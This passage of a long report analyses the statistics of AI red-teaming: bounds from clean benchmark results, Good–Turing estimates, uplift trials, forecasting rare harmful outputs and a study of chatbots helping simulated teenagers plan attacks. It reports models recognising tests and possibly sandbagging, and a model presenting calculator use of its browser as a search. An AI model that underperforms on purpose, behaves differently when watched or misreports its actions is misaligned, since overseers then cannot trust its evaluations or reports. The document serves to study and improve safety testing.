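| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean run on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur, who works for a security company's research arm, concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

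Real tests are usually weaker than the table suggests, because the attempts are not fully independent. Benchmark writers often write many versions of a prompt from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. If 300 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 88 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3.4 per cent.

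The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Testing each request only once can also mislead, since language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, 10,000 times each. With one try per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. Some of that 74 per cent may be judge error, because a judge model that wrongly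 flags one answer in 10,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one in that many tries. Rewording also had a large effect. The estimated chance that another model would answer a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the worst of 25 straightforward paraphrases.

### Open-ended search: the Good–Turing estimate

An open-ended search usually finds something, so its organisers mainly want to know how much is left to find. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The red team sorts its findings into types, counts the types that have appeared exactly once (*f₁*), and divides by the total number of findings (*n*):

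chance that the next finding is a new type ≈ f₁/n.

If 200 findings include 30 types seen only once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15 per cent. The method treats each finding in turn as if it had come last. Only the 30 one-offs would then have been new, because every other finding shares its type with at least one of the remaining 199.

Böhme applied this method to software testing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species and the tester as an ecologist collecting samples. The method can help even when testers have found no errors, because the first input to expose an error would count as a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the estimated chance of finding a new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. A red team could do something similar by sorting all its conversations into types, including the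 harmless ones.

Thousands of very rare types of harm could remain even when the estimate is 15 per cent, so the team can't conclude that it has found 85 per cent of the types. The formula also doesn't account for how serious the missing types are. The result depends, too, on how the team sorts its findings. If it puts every insult under "offensive language", it will have fewer one-offs than if it separates insults by target, and will get a more reassuring figure from the same transcripts. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which adapts the method to machine learning, treats the choice of categories as a key step.

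### Why adaptive testers break the assumptions

Both formulas assume that testers sample at random from a fixed pool of possible inputs. Good red-teamers instead learn from each refusal and change their approach. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 per cent, but the messages aren't independent. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial.

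One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it works much more often on unsafe models than on acceptable ones. Suppose it would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. A failure would then be nine times as likely on an acceptable model as on an unsafe one, so it would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. If the campaign would instead break acceptable models 85 per cent of the time, a failure would lower the odds by only a third.

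These percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a team needs to test its method on a positive control, a model known to have the weakness, and record how often the method succeeds. It also needs to estimate how often the method succeeds against acceptable models. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable control models but almost never report the success rate on them.

The Good–Turing estimate can be far too low when the tester adapts. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied automated software testers that learn from their earlier inputs. Such a tester becomes more likely to find a particular error as it learns, so the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

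Estimates can also be too high because one input often reaches several new parts of a program together, and the usual method counts them as if they were unrelated. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that testers using the usual method would waste seven times as much time before stopping as testers using their corrected method.

An automated attacker may also stop finding new types of failure because its methods have narrowed. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* describes three runs in which the attacks lost 37 to 39 per cent of their variety by the twelfth round, even though their success rate had risen. A falling Good–Turing estimate could therefore reflect the attacker's narrower methods more than a shortage of faults in the model. Repeating the search with new testers who haven't seen the earlier results would help distinguish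 the two explanations.

### Uplift trials and statistical power

In an uplift trial, "finding nothing" means that people with the AI did not do measurably better than people without it. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the two groups' true success rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, each group needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

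people. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. Detecting a rise in success from 5 to 10 per cent therefore takes roughly 430 people in each group. A rise from 5 to 25 per cent would take only about 46, but a rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent would take nearly 1,500.

A trial can easily miss an important effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant should not be reported as "no uplift". Suppose 5 per cent of people succeed in both groups. With about 75 people per group, roughly the size of the 2025 laboratory trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from −7 to +7 percentage points, so the AI could still have doubled the success rate. With 430 per group, the interval would shrink to about ±3 points, which would rule out a doubling. Organisers should decide before the trial how much uplift would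 be unacceptable, and then check whether the interval excludes it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will give a harmful answer on any one try. A thousand requests may all get harmless answers, even though some have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and others one in a billion. The highest of these probabilities can help predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to get a harmful answer.

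The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, and extend the line to rarer requests. They tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

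A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test of 900 requests that found nothing would give no forecast of the worst case. The results depend on some favourable conditions, since the requests in the small and large sets came from the same source and the simulated attackers did not adapt. To save computing power, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of every possible harmful answer.

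Angell and colleagues avoid that last shortcut. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the copy. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

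*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of extreme behaviour that only requires sending prompts and reading the answers. The method generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, searches for similar prompts that produce worse ones, and repeats. Multiplying the shares of prompts that pass each stage gives the overall probability. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, for example, the behaviour has a probability of one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used the method to measure excessively long and repetitive answers, not dangerous information. The probabilities also apply to artificial prompts, so they don't predict how often real users would encounter the problem.

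Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models and had a newer OpenAI model write the next answer. They compared this simulation with the company's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously caused trouble. Where the frequency of a banned kind of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the usual test.

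Predicting frequencies was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

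### Comparing one model's result with another's

A developer may present a clean or nearly clean result as evidence that its model is safer than a competitor's. Chouldechova and colleagues showed in the earlier examples that comparing two attack success rates can't support this claim if the testers counted attempts differently or the judge was more accurate on one model.

Chouldechova and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the way successes are counted can have a large effect. They sent 160 unmodified requests to a model that had appeared to be among the safest in an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. With 50 tries per request, the judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak method in the earlier comparison had scored 88 per cent, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, but repeated tries may account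 for much of the apparent success of a sophisticated attack.

Some of the requests weren't harmful either. The earlier comparison included ten requests about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A model with a perfect score on such a test might just be refusing harmless questions.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring the same answers. The choice of scoring method and cut-off could change the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiments covered only two open-weight models and English requests, but they show that a model can get a clean result because the scoring was lenient.

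Even with perfect scoring, sample size would remain a problem. To detect a difference between harm rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent with 80 per cent power, evaluators would need about 4,670 prompts for each model, more than twice as many as the largest test set Kaur examined.

### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

Making more attempts reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a mistake that affects every attempt. If all the testers use poor tools or too little computing power, thousands of attempts may miss an ability that a better-equipped attacker would find, as UK AISI's test with larger token budgets suggests.

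Positive controls can show how serious this problem is. In the Anthropic experiment, the auditing agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. If it also had a 70 per cent chance of finding a natural fault and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would lower an initial 10 per cent chance of such a fault to about 3 per cent.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make the result look reassuring. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In a safeguard test, it might refuse a request that it would normally answer.

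Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own behaviour and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Exam-style questions and similar formatting often made the tests recognisable. Replayed conversations were much harder to distinguish from real use.

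These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked to and given the whole transcript. They don't show that it noticed during the test or changed its behaviour. The model's written reasoning provides more direct evidence. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it might be in such a test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. A monitoring model judged that this reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations. This is good reason to distrust a clean result from an obvious test, though it isn't evidence that models routinely hide dangerous abilities.

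Repeating a test thousands of times wouldn't help much if the model can tell it is being tested. As Kaur points out, the model may follow a single policy throughout, and its answers would then mostly be evidence about that policy. A positive control could also mislead if the control model tries its best and the model under test doesn't. Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

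### What a developer would have to show

Before testing, the developer should state what result would justify release. Kaur uses two judgements to calculate how far a clean result must lower the odds that the model is unsafe: how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test, and how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, the result must lower the odds by a factor of 100. Showing that the harm rate is 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent would then take 915 independent prompts with no harmful responses. For rates a hundred times lower, it would take about 92,000.

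For still rarer catastrophic harms, a developer can't realistically get enough evidence from testing prompts alone. It could instead argue that the model lacks knowledge an attacker needs. It would then have to show that its testers, with tools and a budget comparable to the attacker's, can find that knowledge in a control model that has it. If the developer relied on safeguards for its argument, testers would need to attack the version planned for release persistently and adapt their methods as they went.

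The developer must also publish enough detail for readers to interpret the result. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that four of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the company had generated five responses to each prompt, and Kaur notes that readers can't calculate the rate per response from the report. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

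Finally, the developer should make a prediction that it can check after release. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003 per cent or more of GPT-5.4's conversations on ChatGPT, the rate that the rule of three would give for 100,000 clean conversations. Their automated audit of real conversations found none. This claim is much more informative than "we found nothing", but it depends on the audit recognising new misbehaviour. The main evidence that it can is that it would have caught one fairly common fault, the calculator trick, before the release of GPT-5.1.

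## How should effort be divided between broad search and narrow tests?

A broad search yields something from the first hour. At DEF CON in 2023, contestants with 50 minutes each got chatbots to invent geography and make mistakes in maths. New discoveries then become rarer, because testers come across the common faults early and keep finding them again. (The previous section described ways to estimate how many remain.)

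A targeted assessment yields very little until experts have put in a large, fixed amount of time. Anthropic estimated that a project like its 2023 biology assessment takes more than 100 hours of specialist work. An organiser who runs out of money after 50 hours may have an incomplete threat model and no answer. A finished assessment can change a decision about a catastrophic hazard, but it mostly misses anything outside its threat model.

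The two options are equally good per hour when

p × h = (q × H) / F,

where *p* is the chance that an hour of broad search leads to a fix, *h* is the harm that fix averts, *q* is the chance that an assessment changes a decision, *H* is the harm averted by the better decision, and *F* is the number of hours the assessment takes.

### A worked example

Suppose each hour of broad search has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a fix that averts 1 unit of harm, so it averts 0.02 units on average. Suppose also that a 100-hour targeted assessment has a probability *q* of changing a decision, and that the change would avert 1,000 units. The assessment then averts an average of 10*q* units per hour. The two are equally good uses of time when *q* is 0.2 per cent, which means that one assessment in 500 changes the decision.

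Whether 0.2 per cent is realistic depends on at least three other estimates: the chances that the model is dangerous in the way the testers suspect, that they detect the danger, and that the developer acts differently as a result. If these are 2, 50 and 20 per cent, *q* is 0.2 per cent. An analyst who halves all three gets 0.025 per cent and will think broad search is eight times as good as the assessment. Another who doubles them gets 1.6 per cent and will think the reverse, and nobody has data that would settle a disagreement this large.

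Developers are probably more likely to act on the results than they used to be. None of the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 stopped a release. Since then, two developers have acted on inconclusive results. Anthropic has added protections to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI has paused some work on Astra, because neither could rule out a serious danger.

*H* is even harder to estimate. Raising it from 1,000 units to a million lowers the break-even *q* to 0.0002 per cent, and no amount of testing experience could confirm or refute a probability that small. Someone who is free to choose *H* can therefore justify assessing almost any hazard that is frightening enough. But the estimate of *h* may also be too low, because one fix to a popular chatbot can protect many later users.

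The calculation also assumed that every hour of broad search is equally productive. Suppose instead that the chance of a useful fix starts at 2 per cent per hour and halves every 100 hours.

| Block of broad search | Expected harm averted | Value of *q* at which a 100-hour assessment does as well |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 hours | 1.44 units | 0.14% |
| Second 100 hours | 0.72 units | 0.07% |
| Third 100 hours | 0.36 units | 0.04% |
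| Fourth 100 hours | 0.18 units | 0.02% |

If *q* is 0.05 per cent, the assessment is expected to avert 0.5 units. In that case, a team with 300 hours should spend 200 on broad search and the remaining 100 on the assessment. A team with only 60 hours should spend them all on broad search, because the assessment takes 100 hours and may be worth nothing if left unfinished.

Hours also differ in price. If an hour with a virologist costs as much as ten hours with an ordinary tester, the assessment costs as much as 1,000 hours of broad search. At the original constant rate, that search would avert 20 units, and the break-even *q* would rise from 0.2 to 2 per cent.

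### From exploration to a repeatable test

Broad search and narrow tests compete for testers' time, but each can also make the other more productive. Suppose a tester doing broad search poses as an angry teenager while talking to a chatbot. After some remarks about bullies and past school shootings, the tester asks for a map of a local school, and the chatbot provides it. The map is harmless in itself, but the chatbot failed to take the earlier messages into account.

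People who assess threats of school violence could then turn this observation into a threat model. They would know which remarks should cause concern, what real attackers tend to ask next, and whether a good reply should include a crisis line as well as a refusal. A language model could write hundreds of variations with different grievances, targets and languages, and the developer could test every new version of the chatbot on them. Anthropic used much the same process for national-security and election risks.

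If 80 of an assessment's 100 hours go into threat models, scoring keys and software that can be reused for the next model, the second assessment takes only 20 hours. The break-even *q* then falls from 0.2 to 0.04 per cent. A developer that plans to release many models should therefore be more willing to spend those 80 hours than one that plans to release a single model.

A repeatable test also helps with a weakness that CSET identified in red-teaming. Each exercise tests a model at one moment, so later changes to the model or its safeguards can make the results obsolete. An automated test can run after every change and catch a fault that has come back.

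However, the fixed test loses much of what made the original discovery possible. The program sends the next message on its list instead of noticing something odd and following it up, as the tester did. The scoring rule reflects one group's view of what was wrong, even if another group would have objected to something else in the same transcript.

Developers also tend to fix what they measure. Suppose retraining raises a chatbot's refusal rate on the school-violence test from 60 to 95 per cent, but only from 60 to 65 per cent on new conversations written by people who have never seen the test, because the chatbot has mostly learned to recognise the test. A developer that had stopped paying for new conversations would see only the first improvement and might consider the problem solved.

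As a precaution, the team can withhold some of the cases from the people who train the model, and have testers attack each fix freely before it relies on the automated score. The team should also keep the original transcript and a note of why it mattered, because a later team may otherwise keep the prompts without remembering what harm they revealed.

Narrow tests can suggest subjects for broad ones too, as the hacking evaluations did when models strayed onto real companies' systems. CSET suggests releasing a model to a limited group first and passing the patterns in their behaviour to the red team, to give it a better idea of what ordinary users do. Weidinger and colleagues found that red-teamers spent very little time on the requests for advice that led real users into trouble, a problem that a limited release could help with.

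### The objection to a security frame

The arithmetic depends on agreement about how to count harms. Critics of current priorities object that those who count them come mostly from AI companies and the security field, and tend to prioritise threats from hypothetical adversaries over the harm AI is already doing to people.

OpenAI's public contest for gpt-oss in August 2025 offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported vulnerabilities. The areas of interest included deception by the model, deliberate underperformance in tests and misuse of software tools. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomes the contest but notes that it did not emphasise child sexual abuse material, harmful misinformation, or emotional attachments to chatbots that could end in tragedy. OpenAI's accompanying paper on worst-case risks concentrated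 on biology and cyberattacks by determined attackers. Weedon accepts that stopping such attackers is important, but argues that this work should not consistently overshadow harms that are already occurring.

Prize rules that reward only new discoveries also give participants no reason to report that an old fault is still there. Weedon wants companies to disclose which risks they chose to fix and why, and whether the findings led to changes or only to documentation.

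Singh and colleagues, writing for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, ask whose interests red-teaming protects and who defines bad behaviour. They want public discussion of what safety people can reasonably expect from AI, starting from everyday experiences of harm. They also think testing a model through prompts leaves out too much. Research on disasters such as Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle has traced accidents to routine practices. Red teams in other fields often find gaps in an organisation as well as faults in its equipment.

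Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a different criticism when she called Anthropic's nuclear classifier "security theater". She was disputing whether the work protects anyone from the hazard it is meant to address. If she is right, a developer should reconsider the project even if it has no better use for the money.

The debate often merges two choices, one between broad and narrow methods and the other between security hazards and everyday harms. OpenAI's contest was a fairly broad search focused on security. A controlled trial of whether a chatbot worsens eating disorders would be a narrow test of an everyday harm. Critics who want more attention to everyday harms therefore have no particular reason to prefer open-ended testing, and may get stronger evidence from a targeted assessment.

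The evidence that security work has displaced other work is much stronger for governments than for companies. UK AISI has dropped bias from its remit, and the US framework of 2026 covers only hacking. The evidence for companies is weaker partly because, as CSET notes, outsiders have little insight into private red-teaming. In 2024 Anthropic was testing for national-security hazards, but it was also working with Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation.

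Those partnerships show that a company can treat people outside the security world as experts. But Anthropic still chose the topics, starting from its own usage policy. It also acknowledged that most of its red-teaming was in English and typically from the perspective of people in the United States. The critics have a good case that the range of testers was too narrow, whether or not security was the cause.

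### Simulated teenagers planning violence

A March 2026 study offers a useful test of both positions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, worked with CNN to find out whether chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) adds that the simulated boys were in the United States and Ireland.

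In the study described in Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, each conversation had four prepared messages. The first two suggested that the user might be thinking of violence, for example by asking about famous school shooters, and the last two asked for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a gun. The researchers ran 18 scenarios twice on each of ten chatbots, which produced 720 replies to the requests for help, or 72 per chatbot.

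About 75 per cent of the chatbots' replies gave "actionable assistance", and 12 per cent discouraged violence. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, with refusal rates of 68 and 54 per cent respectively (Desmarais, 2026, *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks*). Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

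Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of its replies. Every chatbot gave the same number of replies, so the other nine must have averaged about 5 per cent. Claude also discouraged the user more often than it refused, so refusing and discouraging are separate skills.

The sample is large enough to separate the best chatbots from the worst but not to rank those in between. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is too large to be due to chance. Claude refused 49 times out of 72 and My AI about 39 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The 72 replies came from only 18 scripts, which weakens the comparison further.

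CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, concluded that the technology to prevent this harm exists and that companies lack the will to use it. Claude's results support the first claim, although even Claude failed to refuse in nearly a third of cases. They don't establish why other companies did worse. The published accounts don't mention a control group of harmless conversations. A new student has a good reason to ask for a school map, but without such a control group, a chatbot that refused all requests of this kind would have got a perfect score.

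### The companies' replies

OpenAI objected that it had introduced a new model since the tests. Google made the same point, and Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes. As with GAO's test, the time since testing limits how well the results apply to current products, but it doesn't excuse the products teenagers were using in late 2025.

This objection is easier to settle than the one about GAO's test, because the CCDH study used a fixed script. OpenAI could run the same 36 conversations on its new model and publish the results. It should also add some new scripts, because any company that has read the report could train its model to recognise the old ones.

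In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published seven weeks after the study, OpenAI says ChatGPT should discuss violence for factual, historical or preventive purposes but refuse instructions or planning that could meaningfully enable it. The company accepts that a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a longer pattern, and says it has improved how ChatGPT recognises such patterns. CCDH tested a very similar ability, but OpenAI's statement gives no test results, so readers can't tell how much ChatGPT has improved.

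Google also argued that its current model gave the simulated attackers nothing useful that they couldn't get from a library or an ordinary web search. The published accounts don't describe a baseline comparison with a search engine, so the study has the same limitation as GAO's test.

But uplift isn't the only thing that matters when a child seems to be planning a shooting. A shop assistant who hears a 13-year-old talk about revenge and then ask about knives should react, even if another shop sells the same knives. CCDH was partly testing whether a chatbot reacts appropriately to a warning sign, and a comparison with a search engine wouldn't measure that.

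The study doesn't fit neatly on either side of the argument about priorities, because it used a narrow method, with one hazard and a prepared script, to examine the kind of everyday product failure that worries critics of the national-security framing. Yet CCDH's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, warned that companies were putting "public safety and national security at risk". If even a group that studies online hate feels the need to mention national security, the critics are probably right that the phrase helps a harm get attention.

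The results give less support to the claim that security testing comes at the expense of ordinary users. Anthropic has invested heavily in national-security tests, and its chatbot did best. Google and OpenAI also run such tests, and both of their chatbots helped in more than half of cases. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that doing more of one kind of testing means doing less of the other.

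### Harms that have already happened

Real attackers have used chatbots. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* lists a man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosives, and a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates that May. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the attacker eight months earlier.

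The legal consequences have grown quickly. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. By September, the company faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and wrongful death, including 30 new ones about Tumbler Ridge (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

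These cases show that everyday harms can be severe and hard to reverse. They don't prove that the chatbots caused the deaths, since lawsuits contain allegations and some of these attackers might have gone ahead anyway. Anyone who demands a baseline before accepting that AI helps people make weapons should demand one here too. The evidence for present harms is stronger in one important respect, because the attacks happened and investigators can examine the conversations, while nobody has comparable records of an AI-assisted pandemic.

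Tumbler Ridge also supports Singh and colleagues' argument for testing organisations as well as models. OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's account and the company banned it, but it did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The attacker then opened a second account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported allegations that the company's global affairs team had overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies.

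However the courts rule, thousands more prompts would not have tested the staff's decision about the account. An exercise could have given staff a fictional account with similar warning signs and recorded who made the decision, how long it took and whether a banned user could return. It would resemble the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, which exposed similar uncertainty about who should respond.

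### Severity, irreversibility and special knowledge

Defenders of security testing can accept all of this and still argue that some hazards deserve priority. A weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 could kill more people than thousands of shootings, so even a small reduction in the risk would be worth a great deal of expert time. This argument is sound but incomplete, because a hazard's priority depends on *q* as well as *H*. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear uplift for novices, but later models are much more capable, so *q* is very uncertain. A severe hazard justifies some expensive tests, but not every test related to it.

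Whether a release can be reversed is a clearer guide to when to test. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot after the first reports of harm, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Weedon makes this point about gpt-oss, whose licence lets developers modify it freely and leaves OpenAI unable to enforce safeguards or revoke access. This is a strong reason to do the slow, expensive assessments before an open release. The same reason applies to testing whether a downloadable model encourages suicide, so it doesn't justify putting security hazards first.

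The defenders' third argument is that governments have special knowledge. Anthropic noted in its 2024 recommendations that much of the expertise for national-security testing would be in government agencies, and its later work with NNSA on nuclear weapons supports this. But people outside government have special knowledge too. In Google DeepMind's STAR study, raters from the groups targeted by hate speech saw violations more often than other raters.

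The argument from knowledge is more about who should run a test than how many tests to run. A nuclear weapons scientist can't easily switch to judging stereotypes in Tamil, so cancelling the scientist's project wouldn't necessarily produce a better bias test. The two kinds of work compete mostly for shared resources, such as money, computing power, engineers and time before a release. Anthropic recommended that governments fund public bodies and nonprofits to test "a variety of domains", with national security as one example.

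### Splitting a limited budget

A team can get much more from a targeted assessment by doing it in stages. Suppose a 10-hour screening test checks whether a model has the basic knowledge a dangerous task requires, and one model in ten passes. A full 100-hour assessment has a 2 per cent chance of changing a decision for a model that passes and no chance for one that fails. Giving every model the full assessment yields an overall *q* of 0.2 per cent, at which targeted assessment only matches broad search in the worked example.

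With screening, the expected time falls to 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 hours per model. The expected benefit is still 2 units, so each hour averts 0.1 units, five times as much as an hour of broad search. If the screening test missed half of the models that should pass, each hour would still avert about 0.067 units. But the team would wrongly clear some of the models it most needed to assess, a serious problem that the average doesn't reflect.

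It makes sense for a red team to begin with a broad search and inexpensive screening, then commit expert time where either raises concern. The team should leave some hours unassigned so that it can follow up surprises. It should also continue some broad search after the narrow tests begin, or it will find only harms it already suspected.

Repairs need a share of the budget too. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) used an account for a simulated Irish teenager to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's public form. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company answered one within two weeks, without identifying which report it meant or saying that it would fix the problem. Reports from the public may go to different staff from a red team's findings, so this doesn't show how often OpenAI repairs the faults its own testers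 find. But the 2 per cent in the worked example was the chance of a fix, and finding a fault prevents no harm unless someone acts on it. If testers find 30 serious faults a month and engineers can repair only ten, the company should hire more engineers before it pays for more testing of either kind.
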